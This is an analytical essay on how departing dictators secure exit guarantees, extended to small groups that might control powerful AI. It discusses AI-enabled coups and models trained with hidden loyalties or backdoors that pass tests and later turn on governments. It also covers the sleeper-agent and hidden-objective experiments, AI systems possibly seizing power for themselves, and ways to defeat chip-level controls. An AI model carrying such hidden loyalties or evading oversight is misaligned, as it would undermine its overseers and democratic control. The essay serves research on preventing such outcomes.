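The juntas in Turkey and Argentina both granted themselves immunity before leaving office in 1983. Turkey's immunity clause lasted 28 years, while Argentina's amnesty lasted three months. Argentina's army had been defeated in war before the new government took over, and Turkey's had not.

A self-enforcing guarantee is one that each side prefers to keep, or cannot break, without a court or an outside power to enforce it. Elected politicians in Myanmar could not break the army's guarantee, because no number of their votes could remove the reserved seats. Most guarantees depend instead on what the new government prefers, and that can change. Five things can support them:

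- Force in reserve. The old rulers can still stage a coup.
- Allies who win votes. Friendly parties hold enough seats to block prosecution or repeal.
- Secrets. Each side could ruin the other by publishing what it knows.
- An outside guarantor. A foreign power shelters the ruler or punishes whoever breaks the deal.
- Terms that expire. The promise has an end date, so it costs the new government less to keep.

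An outside guarantor is strictly a substitute for self-enforcement. It also has a commitment problem of its own, because it may lose interest.

### Force in reserve

Sutter thought that the threat of a coup could hold elected politicians to a deal that they would otherwise break.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that trials of the old rulers are worth 3 to the new government and that it would lose 20 in a coup. If trials raise the chance of a coup by 25 percentage points, the expected loss is 5, so the government keeps its promise. Once the added risk falls below 15 points, trials are worth holding. The government might also take a smaller step worth 0.5 that adds only 2 points of risk, for an expected loss of 0.4. A series of such steps can remove the protection it promised without openly breaking the promise.

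If Sutter is right, military rulers should be safer after leaving than rulers without an army of their own. Albertus and Menaldo's data on transitions since 1875 partly support this. Personalist dictators were more likely than military ones to suffer exile, prison or death within a year. But leaders of single-party regimes, whose parties' main asset was votes rather than an army, also did better than personalist dictators, though that difference is less certain.

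### Votes and inherited constitutions

An old regime's allies in parliament can protect it without a majority. After Bulgaria became a democracy, Andrei Lukanov, who had led its last communist government, faced corruption charges. The former communists held only 44 percent of the seats, but they got the government to drop the case, according to Albertus and Menaldo.

They argue that allies of this kind do best under a constitution the dictatorship wrote. Fearon and Francois's *Elite-Initiated Democratization* counts such constitutions in 37 of 77 democratic transitions between 1946 and 2004. The table uses Albertus and Menaldo's longer list to compare what happened to the last dictator before each transition.

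| Constitution of the new democracy | Transitions | Last dictator exiled, jailed or killed within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the dictatorship | 54 | 5 | 9% |
| New, or from an earlier democracy | 59 | 14 | 24% |

The paper gives these shares as 4 and 12 percent because it divides by all 113 cases. The gap remains after adjustment for the ruler's age and time in office, recent wars and the country's income. But strong regimes are better able to impose a constitution and also harder to punish. Albertus and Menaldo tried to separate the constitution's effect from that of the regime's strength by using the age of the state and the strength of the legislature under the dictatorship. They assume that both factors help a regime impose a constitution but do not otherwise protect its leader. This is doubtful, because a dictatorship with a strong legislature probably also has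 a party that can win seats later.

The count also stops a year after the exit, so Pinochet, Evren and South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan appear in it as unpunished. Chun's chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, won the presidency in 1987, and Chun was not tried while Roh governed. In 1996, under the next president, a court sentenced Chun to death for mutiny, insurrection and bribery, though he was free again by the end of 1997.

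Albertus and Menaldo's *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018) compares how long 76 former dictators, all dead by 2016, lived after leaving office. Those whose countries became democracies under a constitution inherited from the dictatorship lived longer. The book gives the difference as 5.1 percent, but its coefficient, 0.51 on the logarithm of years, implies roughly two-thirds more years.

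Elected politicians may have several reasons to obey a constitution that their opponents wrote. Repeal takes a broad coalition, which is hard to assemble. An open breach gives the army and the old elite a clear moment to act together. A government that ignores one clause also makes it easier for others to ignore the clauses it needs.

The book covers 80 periods of democracy under an inherited constitution, in 49 countries between 1800 and 2006. Politicians changed the text in 50 of them. Democracy collapsed before any change in eight, and in the remaining 22 the constitution was still unchanged in 2006. Few changes hurt the old elite badly. Only 12 constitutions received a major amendment that weakened its position, and although elected governments replaced 26 constitutions altogether, several of the new ones gave the elite further protection.

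The death of the last dictator multiplied the yearly rate of change by about 2.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.4. Albertus and Menaldo think his allies find it harder to coordinate without him, and that younger politicians have no crimes of their own to hide. As a check, they looked at the deaths of caretaker leaders who had governed for less than a year and found no effect, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the dictators'.

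Their main measure also counts minor amendments, and even a major one may leave the guarantee unchanged. The first major amendment they list for Turkey came in 1987, when voters narrowly lifted a ban on pre-coup politicians, but the junta's immunity lasted until 2010.

### Secrets

Communist rulers in Eastern Europe gave up power on promises of amnesty that no institution could enforce, and their opponents often kept those promises. In *Captured Commitments*, Nalepa argues that both happened because the opposition had "skeletons in its closet". The secret police had recruited informers inside opposition movements, and the regime knew far better than the opposition's leaders how many there were. A new government that opened the files to expose the old regime might ruin itself by revealing informers in its own ranks.

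A small version of her game, with invented numbers, shows how this works. The files name either many opposition members or few. Once in government, the opposition gets 0 if it keeps the files closed, 4 if it opens them and finds few names, and −8 if it finds many. If m is the probability it gives to "many", opening them is worth

4(1 − m) − 8m = 4 − 12m,

which is negative when m is above one third. An opposition that thinks the chances are even would lose 2 on average by opening the files, so it keeps its promise. It does so even if hardly any of its members informed. The ruler gets 3 if he leaves and the files stay closed, against 0 for staying, so he leaves.

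Now suppose the opposition thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the files name many of its members. Opening the files is then worth 1 to the opposition, so it would open them if every ruler left regardless of what they contained. But the ruler knows what they contain. If they name many opposition members, their release hurts him little, say a payoff of −1, because his accusers are exposed too. If they name few, his payoff is −5. His decision to leave is therefore a sign that the files may be dangerous to the opposition.

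This version has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, in which a ruler with many names always leaves. A ruler with few names bluffs by leaving two-thirds of the time. An opposition that sees a ruler leave then raises its estimate of m from a quarter to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 2/3) = 1/3,

at which it has no preference between opening the files and keeping them closed. It opens them three times in eight. That makes leaving worth 3 × 5/8 − 5 × 3/8 = 0 to the bluffing ruler, the same as staying. A ruler with almost nothing on his opponents can therefore leave with some protection, because they can't be sure he is bluffing.

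Nalepa illustrates her results with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which differed in when they introduced lustration, the screening of public figures for past collaboration. Poland's communists negotiated their exit in 1989. In June 1992 the interior minister, Antoni Macierewicz, gave parliament lists of supposed informers that included President Lech Wałęsa and the head of Macierewicz's party. Both denied having informed, and parliament dismissed the government that night. Poland did not pass a lustration law until 1997. Hungary, which also had a negotiated exit, passed one in 1994. Czechoslovakia's regime collapsed within weeks in late 1989, and by October 1991 a law barred former informers and senior communists from many public posts.

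The order fits the model, but bargaining strength alone could also explain it, because the Czechoslovak communists had the least power to make demands. Secrets also lose value as parties bring in leaders too young to have informed.

A guarantee that rests on secrets may also distort the new democracy. Ang and Nalepa (2019), in *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies?*, argue that the old elite can extort policy concessions from former collaborators who win office by threatening to expose them. Lustration prevents this by making their collaboration public, but it also removes the old elite's protection.

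### Outside guarantors

A host country can go back on its word, as Nigeria did with Charles Taylor after less than three years. Guarantors who send soldiers have a better record. In a 1997 study of civil wars between 1940 and 1990, Barbara Walter found that peace talks succeeded whenever an outside power agreed to enforce the result, and usually failed otherwise. Outside powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that look likely to hold, which would make guarantees seem more effective than they are. These guarantors also mainly had to protect fighters during disarmament, whereas a former dictator needs protection for life.

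Foreign governments can also protect a ruler by declining to act against him. In 2014 Albertus and Menaldo expected this to help Myanmar's generals, reasoning that because Myanmar is not a member of the International Criminal Court, a prosecution would need a referral from the UN Security Council, which the United States would be reluctant to support while the generals were liberalising. But in 2018 the court's judges found that they had jurisdiction without a referral, because part of the alleged crime, the army's expulsion of Rohingya across the border, took place in Bangladesh, which is a member.

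### South Africa's sunset clauses

In 1992 South Africa's white government could not restore order without the African National Congress (ANC), and the ANC could not overthrow it. Joe Slovo, chairman of the South African Communist Party and an ANC negotiator, argued in an article that year that the ANC was not dealing with a defeated enemy. He proposed a "sunset clause" under which the two sides would share power for a fixed number of years. He also suggested job or pension guarantees for officials and soldiers, and an amnesty for people who fully disclosed their crimes. Some in the ANC thought this gave away too much, but its leadership adopted most of the plan that November.

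Under the interim constitution of 1993, any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president until 1999, and any party with at least 20 could join the cabinet. The National Party, which had created apartheid, won 82 seats in 1994. The constitution required ministers only to govern in a consensus-seeking spirit, although Albertus and Menaldo write that the cabinet had to decide by consensus. F. W. de Klerk, the last apartheid president, had wanted a veto but did not get one. His party left the government in 1996, three years early, after the final constitution made no provision for power-sharing beyond 1999.

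A promise to share power is easier to keep if it has a time limit. Suppose the new government loses 2 units of benefit a year by sharing power and would lose 12 if conflict returned. It will then honour a five-year arrangement, under which it loses 10, but under a permanent one it would lose more than it would from the conflict. The temporary arrangement still protects the old elite in the first years, when a purge is most likely. In South Africa, officials and soldiers from the old regime kept their jobs, and a general from the apartheid-era army commanded the new one until 1998.

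Guarantees that expire work less well when the threat comes after they end. Zimbabwe's independence constitution of 1980 reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for white voters for at least seven years, and protected landowners against forced sales for ten. Parliament abolished the seats in 1987 and passed a law in 1992 allowing compulsory purchase of land. From 2000 the government seized most white-owned farms, usually without paying for the land.

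South Africa's 1996 constitution gave white landowners a protection with no end date by requiring just and equitable compensation for expropriated property. Albertus and Menaldo blame the negotiated transition for leaving much of the economy in the same hands, and note that Black South Africans earned on average a sixth of what white South Africans did. The South African news outlet Daily Maverick applies their argument to farmland, most of which is still white-owned. Albertus and Menaldo also describe a new Black elite more interested in guarding its own wealth than in sharing it, so the constitution only partly explains the continuing inequality.

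The book opens with South Africa but includes it in neither of its lists of transitions, presumably because it counts a country as a democracy only if power has changed hands between parties, and the ANC has governed since 1994. The book's statistics therefore don't directly cover the best-known sunset clause.

### Amnesty in exchange for disclosure

Parliament set the terms of South Africa's amnesty in 1995. Applicants had to show that their crimes had a political purpose and disclose all the relevant facts to a committee of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, usually in public. Anyone who did not apply could still face trial.

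The offer of amnesty for confession worked only if people feared prosecution. Suppose a policeman faces 20 years in prison if convicted and considers a public confession as bad as three years in prison. If his chance of conviction is 40 percent, staying silent means eight years in prison on average, so he applies for amnesty. If the chance is 5 percent, the average is one year, so he does not apply. In October 1996 one court gave two life sentences to Eugene de Kock, who had commanded a police death squad, and another acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defence minister. A number of policemen applied for amnesty, several of them implicated by de Kock's evidence, but very few army officers did.

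The commission later passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, who took hardly any to court. In May 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up a judicial inquiry into whether anyone had deliberately blocked the cases. For nearly three decades, most people who had refused to confess were about as safe from prosecution as those who had received amnesty. A future government that offers amnesty in exchange for confession will find it harder to persuade people that they risk prosecution if they stay silent.

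### Does it matter if a guarantee fails late?

Some argue that the slow erosion of a guarantee does little harm because the ruler's generation is old by the time it fails. A ruler deciding whether to leave probably gives little weight to distant years. If each year matters 90 percent as much as the one before, the first 20 years account for 88 percent of a permanent guarantee's value. The finding that inherited constitutions tend to change after the dictator's death also supports this view, since he has already had the protection he bargained for.

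The opposing claim is that every broken promise makes the next ruler harder to remove. The evidence on exile and on personalist regimes suggests that rulers learn from each other's fates, but it doesn't distinguish a promise that fails after three years from one that fails after 25. An early failure, like that of the promise to Taylor, surely alarms a ruler in his sixties more than a late one.

The argument from age is weaker for a ruler's subordinates. A lieutenant who is 27 when the regime falls would be only 47 after 20 years of protection, and could still be tried for decades. Subordinates can also make an exit fail, as Argentina's government learned in 1987, when a lieutenant colonel led the mutiny against the trials. A guarantee that lasts a ruler's lifetime may therefore be enough for him but not for the men whose obedience he needs to leave.

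A sunset clause avoids some of this damage, because a government that lets a promise lapse on the agreed date has not broken it. This works for cabinet seats and jobs, but officers seem much less likely to accept an amnesty for murder that ends in 20 years, although many who relied on South America's amnesties were protected for only about that long.

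## Reserved control over AI systems compared with military command autonomy

A general who gives up power needs his officers to accept the deal, so its terms have to protect them too. If AI systems did much of a state's work or supplied most of its force, a handful of people could hold power that Pinochet needed an army to hold, and they would have far fewer people to reassure. Their opponents might offer them an amnesty in return for accepting elections, and they might also ask to keep some of the systems.

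Reserved control over AI means that an outgoing ruling group accepts elected government but keeps some power over AI systems, which elected officials cannot take away from it. No country has such an arrangement, and the term is not standard. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to discuss amnesties or other exit guarantees for people who control powerful AI. Writers on the subject mostly focus on stopping a small group from taking power and say little about how to get it to leave. The nearest proposals concern bargains with AI systems themselves. In 2025 Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris suggested that developers could pay models with hostile aims to reveal them. The comparison between AI and armies is therefore an inference from two separate literatures.

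### How a few people could come to control a state

Coups usually need many conspirators, and any of them may refuse or talk. If a plot needs 50 officers and each has a 95 percent chance of going along, the chance that all 50 do is about 8 percent. With three officers it is 86 percent. Real officers do not decide independently, since they tend to join whichever side looks likely to win, but a plot that needs fewer people is still safer for the plotters.

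Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, that very capable AI could reduce the number in three ways:

- Loyal replacements. A president or commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. He no longer needs anyone's cooperation to ignore a court or close parliament.
- Hidden loyalties. The leaders of an AI company secretly train its systems to serve them. The systems pass the buyer's tests, enter the army or civil service and turn on the government later.
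- Exclusive access. A few insiders keep for themselves a model far better than any other at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion, and use it to build up power until they can take over.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their unreleased models, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers could get exclusive, unrestricted use of the company's next system and, without oversight, begin to use it for their own ends. It also considers an unintended seizure of power, in which a government comes to depend on advanced AI for critical strategic operations.

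Some experiments suggest that AI models could be given hidden loyalties. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with deliberate security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training mostly failed to remove the behaviour. In 2025 researchers at the same company gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could not see the model's training data or its weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), failed. These results suggest that someone can plant hidden behaviour in a model and that auditors may need access to its training data or weights to find it, but neither experiment shows that a planted loyalty could survive the far more complicated circumstances of a coup.

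One objection is that rival companies would catch up. If several have models of similar strength, no group has exclusive access, and a government that buys from more than one does not depend on any of them. The Forethought report itself recommends this, but it works less well against a president who chooses all the suppliers. A second objection is that armies still consist mostly of people, who would notice if one man were replacing whole units with machines under his control. This is a good reason to think such a coup is some way off, but a weaker one if armies automate gradually for ordinary military reasons.

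Others doubt that the AI systems would hand over what they had seized. A commenter on the report's page at LessWrong, a discussion site, concedes that a system that took over a country and gave it to the person who asked would be good evidence that developers can make AI obey. But the commenter thinks a coup attempt would also make it very easy for disobedient systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily have people monitor it. The plotters therefore have a reason to hesitate, because their own force could turn on them, as a commander could turn on a dictator who depends on him.

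### Losing influence without a coup

A small group might also gain this position without plotting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities. These systems serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and consent. As AI does more of the work, there is less pressure on these systems to serve people.

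The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a similar case about incentives. Some states that live on oil or minerals do worse at improving ordinary citizens' lives than countries with varied economies, because their rulers do not need a productive population to tax. Drago and Laine expect those who earn their income from labour-replacing AI to have even less reason to invest in schools, wages and welfare, and so to stop. They think this would break the social contract on which democracy rests.

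Chile's copper levy gave the armed forces money without an annual vote, which freed them from the finance ministry's leverage. AI could have a similar effect on a larger scale by freeing a government from dependence on its taxpayers and, if machines also did the policing, on its soldiers.

Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. It found oil in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and its voters kept control of the revenue. This suggests institutions matter most if they exist before the windfall. But Norway's state still needed Norwegians to work and serve in the army, so it did not face the situation Drago and Laine fear.

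*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. This is a weakness in their gradual scenarios, since people who are losing their incomes and influence may strike, riot or elect governments that restrict AI while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that each step looks too minor to provoke such a reaction, which is plausible for some changes but hard to believe of mass unemployment.

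The main consequence for exit guarantees is that voters who lose their leverage gradually have no obvious moment to bargain. They may want a deal only after they have nothing left to offer.

### What the group might ask to keep

Control over an AI system has several parts, and a group could give up some while keeping others. The table matches five of these parts with the military prerogatives they most resemble.

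| What the group keeps | Closest military prerogative | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Custody of weapons | The group can hand over the weights and still have a copy |
| Administrator access: the permissions to instruct, change or switch off running systems | Command of troops, like Pinochet's until 1998 | The holder needs no chain of officers |
| Training rules: whose orders a model follows and which it refuses | Military doctrine and control of promotions | One change alters every copy, while each officer interprets doctrine for himself |
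| Computing capacity: the chips and electricity to run and train models | Earmarked revenue, like Chile's copper levy | Data centres are large and need outside power, so a government can find them and cut them off |
| Security clearance: legal permission to see secret systems and information | Officers' control of defence information | The state issues clearances, so the group needs a law or a deal to keep them |

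Model weights, chips and administrator access are of little use separately. Weights can't be run without chips, and chips alone are useful only to someone who can train a new model. Administrator access matters only while the government keeps using the system, so a government could make it worthless by switching to a substitute.

Control kept through training rules would probably be the hardest to detect. A group could hand over everything else and leave the government with systems trained to refuse to help investigate their makers. If prosecutors relied on those systems to search records, the effect would be close to an amnesty that parliament had never passed and could not repeal. The obstacle would disappear if prosecutors could search the records another way.

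Security clearances could protect the group by keeping outsiders from inspecting its AI systems. Chile's copper law was harder to challenge because it stayed secret until 2016. If only the group's own engineers and a few officials were cleared to inspect the systems, deputies would have to rely on their account of what the systems did. Stepan's list of military prerogatives would miss much of this because it covers the powers of officers, and a company's engineers are civilians.

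### Soldiers refuse, retire and can be replaced

Command autonomy has a limit, because generals need other people to carry out their orders. In late 2022 the heads of Brazil's army and air force refused, by their own account, to help Bolsonaro stay in power. An AI system that obeyed whoever held administrator access would not have refused. Its developers could train it to refuse unlawful orders, but the group that kept control of the system would then decide which orders counted as unlawful.

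But refusal does not always help democracy. Argentina's mutineers refused to face trial in 1987, and Uruguay's army commander locked up court summonses. Forces that reliably obeyed the law would have spared both governments these confrontations. Yet because Bolsonaro was an elected president, a group seeking reserved control over AI systems could argue, as Turkey's generals did, that it would protect the state from dangerous politicians. Its argument would have the same flaw as theirs, because voters could not remove the group.

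Armies also change as people leave them. If 8 percent of the officers who served a dictatorship retire each year, 43 percent remain after ten years and 19 percent after twenty. Chile's elected governments outlasted Pinochet's generation of officers in roughly this way. An AI model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so a system trained to obey one group could still do so decades later. The group could also make as many copies as its chips could run.

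Copying also removes the disagreements that make plots fragile. In the example of the 50 officers, a single refusal is enough to endanger the coup. Fifty copies of the same model are likely to respond in much the same way, so if one obeys, probably all do. Compared with relying on officers, this is worse for democracy if the model is loyal to the plotters and better if it refuses them. Investigators can also test a copy thousands of times in invented situations, which they can't do with a general, but a model with a hidden trigger may behave well in every test that doesn't contain the trigger.

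An elected government with full access to the AI systems would have an advantage over Chile's, because it could retrain or delete every copy it held within weeks, without waiting for anyone to retire. Whether AI makes reserved control more durable than command autonomy therefore depends mainly on who holds the weights and has access to the systems.

In Fearon and Francois's model, generals refuse to leave because an army out of office has a smaller chance of winning power back (pS) than an army in office has of keeping it (S). A group that kept an AI system's weights, administrator access and computing capacity might keep p close to 1, and would then lose little by accepting elections. But it would be safe only because it could still take power back, and voters would have an elected government for as long as the group tolerated it. Myanmar's army tolerated an elected government on similar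 terms until it took power back in 2021.

The group's p could still fall without any action by the government. AI models go out of date quickly, so a group that kept its weights but could not train new models would lose its advantage, perhaps within a few years. This would work like a sunset clause. A group that kept enough computing capacity to train successors might instead grow stronger after it left office. Elected politicians would therefore have good reason to concede old weights before data centres.

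### Who controls the strongest systems in 2026

No company controls a state in this way today, but access to the strongest models is already unequal. Developers' staff use new models before anyone else can. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the US government to examine advanced models before their public release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials therefore see a model early only if its developer agrees.

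Staff can be a check on a company's leaders. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company could not run without the staff who supported him. Staff might also use their power against a chief executive by refusing to follow orders. They have this power because the company needs them, and it would shrink if AI did most of their work.

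Elon Musk's position at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is legally stronger than Altman's was. Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, report that only holders of the company's class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Musk holds around 94 percent of these shares, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie that the provision is uncommon, because boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive. Pinochet's position in 1990 was a little weaker than Musk's, since the president could dismiss him if one other commander agreed.

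SpaceX shareholders would also struggle to sue. Texas law lets the company bar lawsuits from shareholders who together own less than 3 percent of its stock, a stake worth 45 billion dollars at the 1.5 trillion dollar valuation that Mint cites. By contrast, Musk told Tesla investors in July 2025 that he wanted enough control to steer that company but not so much that they couldn't throw him out if he went crazy.

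Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned share offering, gives a company owned by the seven founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board.

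*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. The founders would then lose power as they left, just as Pinochet's generation did. The trust may restrain the founders, but voters have no say in who sits on it.

Founder shares and trusts protect a company's leaders from its investors but not from the state, which can still regulate the company, tax it, break it up or prosecute its officers. This is the main difference from command autonomy, which limited the president himself. If a government ever had to bargain with an AI company, however, these arrangements would largely determine whom it bargained with, and shareholders could not remove that person first.

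### What the White House accord binds

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page in which the companies promise four layers of control over their models:

- internal monitoring of models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into other systems
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
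- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Crowell & Moring note that it states only that turning its promises into law may make sense "over time". It creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards themselves, which Crowell & Moring think may raise antitrust problems.

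On 3 December the companies and Trump's AI task force set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on boards, saying they "will aim" to have their committees meet by the end of January. Missing a deadline breaks no law, although the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would write many of the same principles into law.

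The accord deals mainly with models that misbehave or help outsiders do harm. As Crowell & Moring describe them, none of its four layers limits what a company's own leaders may tell its models to do, or who may hold the weights and administrator access. An outside auditor might find a hidden loyalty, but the 2025 experiment suggests that the auditor would need to see the weights or the training data. The accord leaves the companies to decide how auditors will work.

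The board committees could in principle restrain a chief executive who misused a model. At SpaceX, though, the committee would belong to a board whose majority Musk can elect and remove as long as he keeps most of his class B shares.

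## Technologies that might make guarantees for AI-controlling elites enforce themselves

Suppose a group that controls a country's strongest AI systems agrees to accept an elected government. The group wants protection afterwards, and the government wants to be sure the group has not kept a way to retake power. But the government could change the law protecting the group once it had the systems, and the group could hide a copy of the weights. A technical guarantee would have to prevent both without requiring either side to trust the other or a single referee. Both sides would need to inspect it before giving anything up, and it would have to keep working even if one of them later wanted it to stop.

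Engineers and lawyers have proposed several devices with some of these properties, mostly for arms control, chip exports and commerce. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to offer them to departing rulers, so any application to exit guarantees in this section is an inference.

### Split keys

A cryptographic key is a secret number that unlocks data or signs commands. Threshold encryption splits a key among n holders so that any k of them can decrypt data together but fewer than k cannot, according to a research summary from the cryptologists' association IACR (2025).

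The classic method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret in a curve. To split the number 7 so that any three of five holders can recover it, someone picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and writes

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

The holders receive f(1) to f(5), which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Only one curve of the form ax² + bx + c passes through any three of these points, so any three holders can find it and calculate the secret, f(0). The first three compute 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders learn nothing about the secret, because every possible secret has a curve that passes through their two points. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime.

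Suppose the key unlocks the weights of the group's best model and is split among five holders, any three of whom can use it. The group names one holder, the government names another, and they agree on three independent ones. Either side then needs two of the independent holders to unlock the weights without the other's holder. If two holders die or lose their shares, the other three can still unlock the weights, but the loss of a third share locks them for good. Any three holders who collude can unlock the weights secretly.

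The table assumes that each holder has a 10 percent chance of joining a corrupt plan and a 10 percent chance of losing their share, independently of the others.

| Holders needed, out of five | Chance that enough collude | Chance that too few shares survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Real holders are less independent than this. A government can threaten any holder who lives on its territory. If it gains a say in replacing holders, it can take over the arrangement, as Chile's elected governments nearly did with the appointed senators.

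Counting the votes in the IACR's 2025 election required key shares from all three trustees. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his key and the association had to annul the vote, Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Turner, a journalist at the news site Digit, reports that they have since moved to a rule requiring only two of the three shares.

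Split keys are the most mature of these technologies, and companies already use them to guard large sums of cryptocurrency. But they control access only to the locked copy of the weights. Once three holders have unlocked it, anyone who sees the weights can copy them, and the keys cannot be used to prove that the group did not keep another copy beforehand.

### Hardware that proves what it is running

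Sealed hardware could let people use a model without seeing its weights. Cloud companies already sell a version called confidential computing. The manufacturer builds a private key into each processor. When the machine starts, the processor computes a short fingerprint of the software. A remote verifier sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs it together with the fingerprint. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of a program both sides have inspected. A government could use this method to confirm remotely that a data centre was running only the agreed program, but the proof would not reveal flaws in that program.

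*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design, in which each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could enforce rules on it. Any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys, and could also blow fuses that disable the chip. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), explains that visible traces of tampering are enough to verify how chips are being used, but a guarantee about future use needs chips that disable themselves before an attacker gets round the rules. An exit guarantee concerns future use, so it needs these self-disabling chips, which are still a proposal.

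Whoever physically holds the hardware has the best chance of breaking its security. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company extracted signing keys from current server processors by attaching equipment costing under 1,000 dollars to the memory. A data centre's owner could use such keys to forge the proof.

Manufacturers could also build in a secret way around the protection. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that inspectors take apart a random sample of devices. If they sampled one in 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. This works against someone who needs thousands of chips to train a model in secret. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that stealing a finished model may require only one compromised device,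 which inspectors sampling at the same rate would have a one in 1,000 chance of catching.

### Limits built into chips

A guarantee could ration computing instead of locking up the weights. For example, the group might keep 5 percent of the country's AI chips under a cap that the holders of a split key enforce. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work like temporary passwords. Each licence unlocks a set amount of computing, and once that is used up, the chip stops or slows down until its operator gets another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies forged licences as a key risk.

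Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed a version that would be hard to disable. Thousands of small circuits on each chip would work separately, as follows:

- The circuit generates a random number.
- The licensing authority signs a licence for that number, so nobody can use the licence twice.
- The circuit checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which falls with each operation.
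- At zero, the circuit stops doing some small job that the chip needs, such as routing data.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so the authority never has to send a shutdown command, which would not reach a chip hidden in a shielded room. Ten thousand such circuits would occupy about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip.

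This design exists only on paper, and its weakest point is the licensing keys, which are kept outside the chip. A thief could use them to issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable every chip. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches, and requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key.

Aarne and Petrie would apply a similar rule to changes in what chips allow. A device would accept new rules only if all n approvers, or at least k of them, had signed. In the second case, a party must control n − k + 1 signatures to block a change, or three in a three-of-five arrangement. (They give n − k, one too few.) Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, so that nobody could stay on an old version. A majority could extend the current rules during a dispute, so that one approver couldn't shut everything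 down.

The arrangement would become dangerous if one party secretly found a way around the limits, because it could then refuse to sign any correction and be the only party not bound by them. In an exit deal, that party would probably be the departing group, whose engineers know the systems best.

Aarne and Petrie also model whether two rival states would keep such an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. A state that breaks it first has a probability w of winning the race that follows, and values winning at U. There is also a probability d that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth

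U × (1 − d) × w.

If the value of full control (U) is 1.5 and the chance that a breach succeeds (w) is 0.75, the states keep the agreement as long as the risk of catastrophe (d) is above about 11 percent. A departing group might value full control of its country much more highly. If U is 3, d must be above about 56 percent. Chip limits can help by making a breach less likely to succeed. If they cut w to 0.3, the group keeps the agreement even with no risk of catastrophe.

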